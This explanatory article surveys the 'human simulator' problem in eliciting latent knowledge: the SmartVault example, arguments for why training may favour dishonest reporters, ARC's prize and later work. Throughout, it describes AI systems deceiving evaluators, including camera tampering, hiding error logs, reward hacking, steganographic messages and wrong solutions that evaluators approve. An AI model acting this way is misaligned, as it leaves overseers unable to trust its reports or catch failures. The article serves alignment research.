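# The human-simulator failure mode: will superhuman models trained on human judgments report what they know or what people would believe?

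## What is a human simulator?

A human simulator is an AI model that answers questions with whatever a human would believe from the evidence the human sees, even when the model knows better. A direct translator instead answers by putting its own knowledge of the situation into human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, contrasts the two, though the underlying concern is older. Their answers differ only when people would be mistaken, which is when a person has most to gain from asking a machine.

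The worry comes from how such models learn. Much of machine learning starts from examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph marked "cat" or an answer marked correct. The model produces its own answer for each example, and a number called the loss measures how far those answers are from the labels. Training adjusts the model's internal settings in small steps to reduce the loss, usually by gradient descent. But the people who use the model afterwards care about how well it does on cases outside the training set, which is called generalization. Google's *peril of overfitting*, a teaching page for developers, explains that a model is trained on only a sample of the world, so a good fit to that sample is not by itself a reason to trust the model on new examples.

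Human labels add a difficulty because they record what a person judged to be true, which is usually but not always what was true. A model can fit them by tracking the facts or by predicting what the person would judge.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A person can watch the diamond's room through a camera, but the building also has a vast number of sensors and actuators (motors, locks and so on). Nobody can operate these by hand well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them.

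The core of that system is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might perform, and outputs the footage the camera would record next if the vault performed them. A person watches the predicted footage and judges whether it looks good, and another model learns to predict those judgments. A search then goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted footage the person would judge to be good, and the vault performs that sequence.

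Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are far too complicated. In this design the person judges only the result, as shown on film, and the footage can look right even if the real diamond is gone. A long, baffling sequence may end with a fake on the pedestal, or with an empty pedestal and a camera that shows a picture of a diamond. The person sees a diamond in both cases and approves, so nothing in a search for footage that wins approval rules out such plans.

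The predictor, however, correctly forecast the footage even after the camera had stopped showing the room. It is hard to see how it could do that reliably without taking the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, meaning information that a model uses in its predictions or actions but does not necessarily report. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report it.

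The natural remedy is for the designers to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, that answers questions in plain language. The reporter shares all of the predictor's work on figuring out what is going on. If the judge asks "Is the diamond still there?" and the reporter answers no, the judge can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work.

The reporter's training labels also come from people. People cannot reliably label the most complicated plans, because the fake would fool them. The designers therefore train on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault. A person can follow everything in these cases from the video and the list of actions, and any tampering is crude enough to notice. The designers hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly. This seems reasonable, because the predictor already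 contains an understanding of the situation, and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. But the reporter might instead turn out to be a human simulator.

### Two pictures of one room

To describe the alternatives precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose the machine and the person both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of quantities ("nodes") connected by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first, and each node has probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once the values of a few nodes are fixed, the laws of probability determine how likely each combination of values is for the rest.

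In the machine's net, one node is the action sequence and two others are the footage before and after the actions. The nodes between them represent everything else the machine keeps track of, from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. To make a prediction, the machine fixes the earlier footage and the actions, infers the other nodes, and reads off the later footage. The person also has a net, but with different nodes. The person sees the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, infers the remaining nodes, and answers the question using the relevant ones.

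The report concedes that no real neural network is this tidy. It argues that a method for getting honest answers should at least work when the machine happens to think in a simple way, and that a messier machine would probably be no easier to get the truth from.

The nodes in the two nets don't have to match. A person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the machine might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case because it only requires finding the diamond among the points and setting the person's node to match. The direct translator sets every node in the human's net this way, to what the human *should* believe given what the machine has inferred, and then answers from that net.

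The human simulator takes much less from the predictor. It copies over the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted later footage, all of which the person would see anyway, and then runs the person's own process of inference on them. It fills the net in with what the human *would* believe after watching the video. In symbols, let *z* be the predictor's full account of the situation, *a* the actions, *v₁* the footage so far and *v₂(z)* the footage it predicts. Let *T* be the translation into human terms and *H* the human's inference from the evidence. Then

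- direct translator: answer from *T(z)*
- human simulator: answer from *H(v₁, a, v₂(z))*

The human simulator uses *z* only through the predicted footage, so its answer can't draw on anything the predictor inferred that doesn't show up in that footage.

Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters as short programs for a toy universe, the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to three fixed rules. The people in this universe see only counts of live cells over large blocks of the grid, and they explain the counts in terms of objects that they believe move and decay in certain ways. The direct translator calculates how likely an object is to be at a given place and time by adding up the probabilities of all grid histories with the corresponding pattern of cells there. The human simulator reduces each history to its counts, computes what a person who saw only those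 counts would conclude, and averages the results. Neither program needs any desires, including a desire to deceive.

*ELK prize results*, Alignment Research Center's write-up of a contest for solutions, illustrates the difference between a human simulator and a direct translator with two predicted futures for the vault. The diamond is safe in the first, but in the second a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the footage is identical. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" both times because it bases both answers on the same evidence. The direct translator answers "yes" for the first future and "no" for the second.

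The same write-up describes a thief who steals the diamond behind a screen that plays a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on until the tenth, when it goes up between two camera frames and no viewer could notice. The direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth attempt as about the tenth. The human simulator reports the diamond missing after each of the first nine attempts but present after the tenth, even though the thefts are nearly identical, because a viewer could have caught the ninth but not the tenth.

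### The same contest in numbers

Suppose the reporter trains on 1,000 labelled questions, and people labelled 30 of them wrongly because a fake fooled them. A direct translator that knows the true answers will match 970 labels and be marked wrong on the other 30, even though its answers are correct. A human simulator that models its judges well will match all 1,000, so it scores higher on the only measure that training uses.

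Suppose someone finds the 30 bad labels and removes them. Both reporters now match all 970 remaining labels, and their losses are equal. After training, they are asked 100 new questions about cleverer plans, 40 of which people would get wrong. The direct translator gets all 100 right if it knows the answers, while the human simulator gets 60.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
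| 1,000 training labels, 30 of them wrong: labels matched | 970 | 1,000 |
| The 970 correct labels alone: labels matched | 970 | 970 |
| 100 new questions, people wrong on 40: true answers given | 100 | 60 |

If the same fallible people graded the new answers by eye, the scores would be reversed, with 100 for the human simulator and 60 for the direct translator, so ordinary spot checks would not reveal the problem. The direct translator's advantage also depends on the model knowing the answers. If the model knew only half of the 100 answers, the direct translator would get fewer right than the human simulator.

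Thirty mistakes in 1,000 is a realistic rate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten of the most widely used vision, language and audio test sets. The rate is at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

The kind of mistake matters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) distinguishes noisy mistakes, which nobody could predict, from learnable ones, which follow a pattern. If the 30 errors were slips of the finger, a human simulator could not predict where they would fall. Its best guess at each label would be the true answer, so it would score about 970, like its rival. But it could predict errors caused by a convincing fake, because people fall for it every time. *Evaluation-Conditioned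 Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) makes a similar point about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users: where human feedback errs systematically, a simple bad rule can remove a lot of loss, so training tends toward it.

Friedl and colleagues turn both halves of the example into theorems. They speak of an "evaluation simulator", since the judge need not be human. If the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, they prove, then any model that keeps earning the best possible score however conditions change must be the simulator. (The proof holds for almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the model makes a single decision and its answer does not alter the world it is asked about.)

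When the labels are perfect, the loss alone does not determine which of the two reporters training will find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judge would err anywhere outside the training conditions, a training method that does not favor any model over others that score equally well may produce either reporter. Their example is a model trained to mark code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model may have learned to recognize correct code or code this engineer would pass, and nobody can tell which until it is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch. The theorem shows that this risk exists but not how likely it is, because real training methods do favor some models over others that score equally well. This ambiguity worried Christiano and colleagues enough that they worked mostly on the case without label errors.

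### Wrong, and knowing it

A false answer from a model is not by itself a sign of human simulation. The model may be ignorant, or the question may be a muddle. Christiano and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a clear failure:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
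2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question has to concern something concrete that a person could easily grasp, and the case has to be a central one.
3. The model knows that its answer is wrong. The likeliest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

A thief who swaps the diamond for a glass copy and runs gives a clear case on all three counts. A thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also excludes cases like a machine that understands viruses and a public that blames the flu on miasma, or bad air, because "Was there miasma at the party?" has no clear answer for the machine to withhold. The paper calls the problem restricted to clear cases "narrow" elicitation. The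 human simulator fails even there, on questions as simple as whether an object is in a room.

The third condition depends on what "knows" means, and Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of it. They offer signs that together would be strong evidence that a model knows something. The main sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact in question, and that the model predicts well because of this correlation. In the vault example, something inside the predictor would differ depending on whether the thief had made the swap, and without that difference the predictor would get the footage wrong. Saying that the predictor knows about the swap is a claim about how information flows through its computation, and doesn't imply that it is conscious.

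Friedl and colleagues give a more exact definition, but they assume that the model and the people share one set of concepts. They represent the model's beliefs as a causal diagram with probabilities. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to those beliefs, and truthful if it is correct. Suppose a football referee calls offside on the word of a linesman who is right 99% of the time. If the linesman is wrong this time, the referee has been honest but not truthful. A direct translator can err in the same way, but by this definition it cannot give an answer that is less probable than another according to the model's beliefs.

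*Inside-Out* (2025) tested whether language models know more than they express. It counts a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal state ranks candidate answers more accurately than any method based on its outputs. The test trains a linear classifier to pick out correct answers from the model's internal activity. Across three language models, the classifier beat every output-based method, by an average of 40% in relative terms. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. So models can store knowledge that they don't express. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model failed to retrieve the answer or replaced it with what a human would believe.

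More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a different method and found a much smaller gap. It infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then measures how much of that belief a single direct question would have revealed. For the most capable models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of the full set of responses; for weak models, it was a considerably poorer guide. This is good evidence that the most capable models are consistent, but weaker evidence that they report what they know, because the inferred belief comes from the model's outputs. A model that always answered and acted as a mistaken human would could look just as consistent.

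## Where did the worry come from?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots on human judgments. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes the procedure. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The program fits a reward function, a rule for scoring behavior, to the person's picks. It then trains the robot by trial and error to earn a high score, and shows the person more pairs where it is uncertain which clip is better. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 picks, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

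Another robot, meant to grasp an object, learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people watching into thinking it had a grip. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

This is a modest example. The robot answered no questions, and it need not have known the difference between holding an object and seeming to hold it. Through trial and error, it found a pose that people approved of. The fix also depended on somebody spotting the trick. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the OpenAI post, later turned to cases where nobody can spot such a trick.

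### Facts nobody can check

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check the predictions by waiting for Alice to speak, so Christiano calls what she will say accessible information. To predict her well, the model may also need a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Christiano calls her thoughts inaccessible information because nobody can check that picture.

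Information can be accessible in two ways. A person may be able to check it using other accessible information, or a model trained on accessible information may supply it correctly. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next hour and the next day might also predict the next month correctly. Christiano thought this kind of transfer "dicey". When a reader asked why such a model's answers should count as accessible, he replied that they count only if they are correct, or at least give real evidence about the fact in question, and conceded that this was hard to make formal. The reader answered that this kind of accessibility hardly helps, because nobody can tell whether the transfer succeeded if they can't check the new answers.

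Suppose the trainers want the model to report whether Alice is actually happy. They can't check the answer, but they can insist that it be plausible and consistent with the model's other answers. One model that would pass puts what it has inferred about Alice's mind into words. Another, which Christiano labels BAD, works out which answer would make its trainer happiest and gives that instead.

BAD has an advantage because its substitute question is about something accessible, which a good predictor can already answer. An honest report on Alice's mind needs new machinery to turn the model's picture into language. A weak model using BAD's approach would do badly because it couldn't predict its trainers well enough, but Christiano argued that BAD should score at least as well as the honest model by the time models reach roughly human level. Adding checks doesn't remove the problem, because BAD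 gives whatever answers will pass them. White lines on the floor can stop a robot from using one particular trick, but they don't stop a model from working out what the evaluator will accept.

### The naive training strategy

In a series of posts in 2021, Christiano examined the most obvious way to get honest answers, which he called the naive training strategy. Developers train one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into your account. The training questions are limited to ones that people can answer reliably, and the developers hope that the AI will keep answering honestly when the questions get harder. The SmartVault's designers follow this strategy.

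He wanted the AI to tell people everything it knew that was relevant to the job. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger, and if it expects the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention the talks. An AI that does this follows the *intended policy* of answering honestly and as well as it can. An AI that follows the *instrumental policy* gives good answers only because they get a low loss, so it will start giving bad ones when good answers stop getting a low loss.

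The intended policy was later called the direct translator. The instrumental policy is slightly broader than the human simulator because it covers gaming whatever the training process measures. When training measures agreement with human answers, a model games it by predicting what a human would say.

By Christiano's account, many people expected the naive strategy, or something close to it, to work. He had been talking to machine learning researchers about alignment for seven years, and his impression, which did not come from a survey, was that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to get smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly. He also thought that many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the entire project. In 2020 he had summarized the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism, as despair plus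 the hope of finding some other way to build powerful AI. He disagreed with the skeptics mostly about method, since he wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem was hard before concluding that it was hard. But he had traditionally avoided the naive strategy himself, largely because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy.

### Why honesty might lose

One of the two reasons Christiano first gave for pessimism was that the labels contain predictable errors, and training rewards a model for copying them. He added that careful initial design doesn't fix this. If people keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will eventually produce the instrumental policy, however strongly it favored honesty at first.

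The other reason is that a model may already be able to predict what people would say if asked a question, since people are part of the world it models. The instrumental policy only has to use that prediction as its answer. The intended policy needs rules for translating the model's own concepts into ordinary language, and those rules could be long.

Christiano illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose the model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe, the rules for honest translation take another 10,000, and the pointer to "what would the human answer?" takes 1,000. Suppose also that training favors simple models, so that each extra bit halves a model's chances. The honest model is 9,000 bits longer than the human simulator, which makes it less likely by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. The real numbers could be very different, but even a small difference in length would make the honest model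 much less likely.

His proposed remedy was to make the honest translation pay for itself. The honest model in effect contains the English language twice, once in its translation rules and once in its picture of the people who speak it. So let the model have two outputs, one honest and one predicting human answers, and learn it in two stages. The first stage fixes both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest, on condition that the two outputs agree on a set of reliable training questions. Few possible pictures of humanity would meet that condition, because most of them have people using words wrongly. The condition therefore does much of the work of describing people, and the model needs fewer bits for the job:

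| | Bits |
|---|---|
| World model and human-predicting output only | *N* + 1,000 |
| World model and honest output only | *N* + 10,000 |
| Two outputs, first stage | *N*/2 + 11,000 |
| Two outputs, second stage, after saving 10,000 | *N*/2 − 10,000 |
| Two outputs, total | *N* + 1,000 |

That only lets honest reporting tie with simulating the judges. To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding questions that people get wrong when they answer quickly, and labeling them through slower, more careful investigation. He also wanted to penalize an answer only when the judges were confident that another was better, so that the model wouldn't lose points for being right in an unexpected way. He called the assumptions behind the tie-breaker "somewhat-heroic" and thought the specifics were unlikely to hold up.

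Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, describes working with Christiano on a proposal for getting models to answer honestly. They treated the problem as a contest in which a defender proposes a way of favoring some models over others, and an attacker looks for a bad model that it would favor over the honest one. The bad model they consider is a mimic, which predicts what a human would say. It shares the honest model's picture of the world and procedure for drawing conclusions, and differs only in the last step. The honest model has to understand the question, while the mimic can treat it as a string of characters and look up what a human would say in response.

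Hubinger considered whether there was a problem at all. A world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about language, and perhaps the honest model could reuse it. That seems quite plausible, but it might not work if the world model represents people as collections of neurons, because the information about language would be hard to find. And if the world model represents people complete with their mistakes, the reused information would include those mistakes.

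The two-output remedy then faced a series of attacks. In response to one, the defender changed the agreement condition to cover every possible input where the human could understand the question. The attacker replied by filling in the missing part of the world model with humans who have "rocks for brains". These humans understand nothing, so the two outputs never have to agree, and the condition no longer saves any bits for honesty. Hubinger thought this looked basically fatal to that version.

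Christiano had meanwhile found a third reason for pessimism, which would apply even to a model that had no other use for predicting people. If the model and the human use different concepts to describe the world, the model must translate its concepts into the human's to answer honestly, and that translation may be complicated. A human simulator translates only the footage and infers the rest as a person would. This requires only a description of how humans picture the world and how they expect it to look on camera. That description may be simpler than the full translation, but the simulator's answers leave out anything the model has worked out that the footage doesn't show.

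Even the honest map from the model's concepts to human ones loses information. If the model keeps track of bacteria and the humans have no such concept, the translation leaves out the bacteria and shows only people falling ill for no apparent reason. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but he came to think it was probably manageable, since events that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences that people can understand. The shortcut of reporting what people would believe is more worrying because it also leaves out things that people do understand, such as a hacked camera.

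He admitted that the argument felt shaky. It works only if the map between concepts is more complicated than the human's whole picture of the world, and he had no proof of that. He also didn't believe that people think in the tidy way the example assumes. He considered requiring the map to be continuous, so that small changes in the situation lead to small changes in the answer, but couldn't see how to make it work.

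### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues combined these ideas in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which gave the two policies the names this report uses. They said that many researchers had raised similar problems over the previous ten years. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described its main contribution as a large set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

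The method is a game for two players, though one person can play both. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter. The breaker describes a situation where it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the humans think. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new story. Otherwise, the builder needs a new training method.

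In one round, the builder suggests having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the question wrong, so training will push it toward honesty.

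The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer, who patiently checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter catches every trick the operator can devise, except those that also fool the predictor, and an honest reporter would get those wrong too. It therefore does as well in training as the direct translator, but it fails later, when the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows.

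In another round, the builder proposes penalizing complexity. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Alexander, 2022) explains the reasoning for a general audience. The predictor has already located the diamond, so translating that result should be simpler than simulating an entire human thought process, and the penalty should favor honest reporting. The breaker responds with a form of Christiano's bit-counting argument. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the translator has to look up each of the diamond's atoms and know how to put them together. Once translation is more complicated than simulation, the penalty favors the human simulator.

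A proposal loses this game if the breaker can tell any coherent story in which it fails, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defended this focus on the worst case by arguing that AI might improve so fast that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterward, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also thought this focus might make theory easier, since they could test ideas on simple imaginary cases without waiting for experiments.

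The game doesn't show how likely a failure is. Alexander remarked that many of the objections will strike readers as speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and that the team admits this. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that the approach may miss methods that exploit important structure in realistic models. A method that loses to the breaker has no guarantee of working, but it may still work on a real network.

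The report expressed hope for significant progress within a year, by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

### A prize, and a change of direction

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose solutions to the problem. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem if it got past every counterexample that the center had published so far. The center usually had a new counterexample ready for proposals that did. The number and quality of the entries surprised the organizers, but most entries explored approaches that the organizers had already considered.

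The most common winning proposal was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. A human simulator ignores most of that state, so its answers should be of little help. But a dishonest reporter can hide messages in its choice of words. If the rules prevent this, it can hide them in answers that nobody can check, such as those about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

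Sam Marks won a prize for a version of the continuity idea, which would penalize a reporter for changing its answer abruptly when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. The penalty would apply to a human simulator that reports nine thefts but misses a nearly identical tenth. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning. An honest reporter would then also have to change its answer abruptly. Other entrants tried to detect the human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behavior, but the center replied that a simulator could be disguised.

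One family of proposals assumed, much as many machine learning researchers already did, that a model made honest early in training, while that is easy, would stay honest. Each later update would be small, and switching to dishonesty would take a bigger one. The proposal was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor may at some point pick up an entirely new way of predicting and use it alongside the old one. The reporter would then need a new translation from scratch, and simulating a human could be easier to add. It would end up reporting honestly on some of what the predictor knows and simulating a human for the rest. A counterexample on paper can't settle whether real networks learn in jumps like this.

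The center has since moved from designing honest reporters to the more basic task of explaining mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. It still presents this as the most promising approach to the 2021 report's agenda. If two reporters give the same answers throughout training for different reasons, researchers could in principle tell them apart by explaining those answers.

Most of the current work is only loosely related to question-answering. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and to do so far better than testing random inputs would. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will most likely find no failures. The center's "matching sampling principle" holds that, for any computation that starts from random input, some method can use the computation's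 structure to estimate its average output at least as well as sampling can. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a personal account of how this might lead to a safe AI. Researchers would watch training to see what structure it adds to the model, use that structure to estimate the chance of disaster, then train the model to lower the estimate.

So far the results concern much simpler networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of a network with random, untrained weights without running it, and the method beats sampling for wide networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) offer at least $100,000 for better algorithms, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers, each 256 units wide. Entrants must produce a number,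 rather than defend a proposal against objections as entrants did in 2022.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back to run the center and described its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behavior isn't much harder than finding the behavior itself, which he gives less than even odds. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. If it succeeds, it could be used, for example, to predict when a model's accuracy will deteriorate because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

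Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had conjectured that methods based on structure could always do strictly better than sampling. The center's latest result, which they reported on December 4, gives several cases in which such methods do strictly better, but also a counterexample to the general claim, found by an internal OpenAI model. The counterexample doesn't contradict the original principle, which only requires doing as well as sampling.

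## What harm could a human simulator do?

A human simulator may do very little harm. In the earlier example with 100 hard questions, it got 60 right, as many as people would have got on their own. On this view, the other 40 are only a missed opportunity. The vault's owners are disappointed because they hoped to learn more from the machine than they could from a person, but they are no worse off than before.

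A simulated person also has advantages over a real one. It answers immediately, costs little and never gets tired. It leaves out a particular judge's occasional slips, because they are unpredictable. Its remaining mistakes are human ones, which people have had a long time to learn about.

Some researchers see imitating people as a safety advantage. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced model trained to imitate people would be unlikely to cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A model that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the model to imitate people well.

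Much of Cohen and Hutter's paper responds to stories in which part of the imitator takes over the rest. In one story, predicting people well requires choosing what to pay attention to, so the model develops a component that makes these choices to improve its predictions. The component then seizes the world's resources to predict even better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. Under the simplest theory that fits this experience, its influence ends there, so it would have no reason to try to affect anything outside.

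Participants in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people, and therefore faithful imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. History can't settle whether people would misuse their power in such circumstances, because nobody has ever had that much of it.

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their argument doesn't cover the SmartVault. They consider a model that acts as a person would. In the SmartVault, the simulated person only answers questions while a search chooses the actions, and nothing makes the search choose the actions a person would.

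Cohen's other work suggests that this difference matters. Developers often train language models by trial and error to earn a high reward, with a penalty for behaving too differently from an earlier version that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard when the earlier version predicts how a trusted agent would act.

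### Searching for plans that look good

Suppose the vault's search considers 10,000 plans. Of these, 100 protect the diamond, and the judge, after hearing the reporter's answers, would score each of them 0.95. Another 10 tamper with the camera and would score 0.99. The other 9,890 visibly fail and would score much lower. The search picks the plan with the highest score, so it is certain to pick one that tampers with the camera, even though only 0.1% of the plans do.

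A plan that fakes the camera picture could plausibly score higher than one that defends the diamond, because the faked picture can show a spotless room. When a plan defends the diamond, the camera shows whatever happens, which may include smoke, broken glass and a thief in the room for a few seconds.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the scores contain no information the human lacks. A direct translator would report that the 10 tampering plans lose the diamond, so their scores would collapse and the search would pick one of the 100 good plans. A human simulator reports only what the judge would already conclude from the footage, so its answers don't change the ranking. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a vault with such a reporter would again have an incentive to tamper with its sensors whenever this could fool people.

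The gap between 0.95 and 0.99 matters less. If the fakes only tied with the good plans, a random choice among the top scorers would still pick a fake 9% of the time. If they scored slightly lower, the search would be safe until it found a better fake.

The danger also depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose it draws plans at random from this pool, with repeats allowed, and carries out the one with the highest score:

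| Plans drawn | Chosen plan protects the diamond | Chosen plan tampers | Chosen plan visibly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 100 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| 240 | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

Some searching helps, because good plans are ten times as common as fakes and usually turn up first. After about 240 draws, more searching makes the outcome worse, even though the expected score keeps rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in trained models, where the gap between the score and the true goal grows predictably with the strength of optimization.

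Checking the scores on ordinary cases may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model that produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward depends partly on an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third output, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's normal outputs, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, so anyone who checked a random sample would probably be satisfied. But a model trained hard enough to maximize this reward would produce the third output every time, and average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

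*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about models trained on feedback from people who see only part of what happened. In one of its examples, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can use a setting that hides error messages. If the person isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, hiding a failure earns better feedback than showing it, so the agent learns to hide failures.

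A theorem by Lang and colleagues covers cases where no behavior both looks best to the person and is best. It assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. Under these conditions, the behavior that looks best must either lead the person to overestimate the results more than the best behavior would, or get worse results in order to keep the person from underestimating them, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

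Because of the second possibility, suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem. If the person assumes that the agent skipped any step missing from the log, the agent learns to write long logs that nobody wants to read. A person who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences would avoid the problem, but wouldn't need the log.

Researchers have seen this kind of failure in a real language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on reasoning problems, with a reward based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but much later it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Including true answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. This is encouraging for tasks with known answers,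 but nobody has them for the vault's most complicated plans.

Developers could avoid the danger by not building systems that choose plans by their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would work, but they worry that such systems may be so effective that somebody would have a strong incentive to build one. They would also install more cameras, but they don't want to rely on them, because extra cameras might fail against a sophisticated enough system. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

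### Mistaking an echo for a second opinion

A human simulator can do harm without any search. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a user who believes an AI has become completely honest and asks it for an important superintelligent insight. The AI works out what the user probably already believes, and delights the user by replying that their outgroup (roughly, the people on the other side) causes all the world's problems.

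This user has counted one opinion twice, and the size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose a guard is 80% sure that the diamond is safe and asks a reporter that the guard believes to be right 99% of the time, whatever the guard thinks. The reporter says the diamond is safe. By Bayes' rule, the guard should now be

0.8 × 0.99 / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 99.7%

sure. But if the reporter is a human simulator that looks at the same evidence and reports the more likely answer, it would have said "safe" in any case. The guard has learned nothing and should still be 80% sure. The guard now expects to be wrong about one time in 400, when the true figure is one in five. A guard who would have sent someone to look at 80% may well stay put at 99.7%.

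If people know that a human simulator is giving them a human-level answer, they can discount it and lose only the knowledge that the model didn't report. The mild view of human simulators assumes that people know this, but they may have good reason to think the answer is better than human-level. The vault's predictor forecasts camera footage better than any person could, and anyone can check those forecasts when the footage arrives. People who see that the forecasts are accurate would naturally trust the reporter too, even though they can't check its answers.

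This harm is still hypothetical, since it requires a model that knows much more than its users about things they can't check. As of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had met nobody who thought the problem would prove real but could be left unsolved. Some optimists didn't count on honest answers being easy to get. They expected to rely on weaker AIs, whose work people can follow, until those AIs helped find something better.

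### Sharing one set of blind spots

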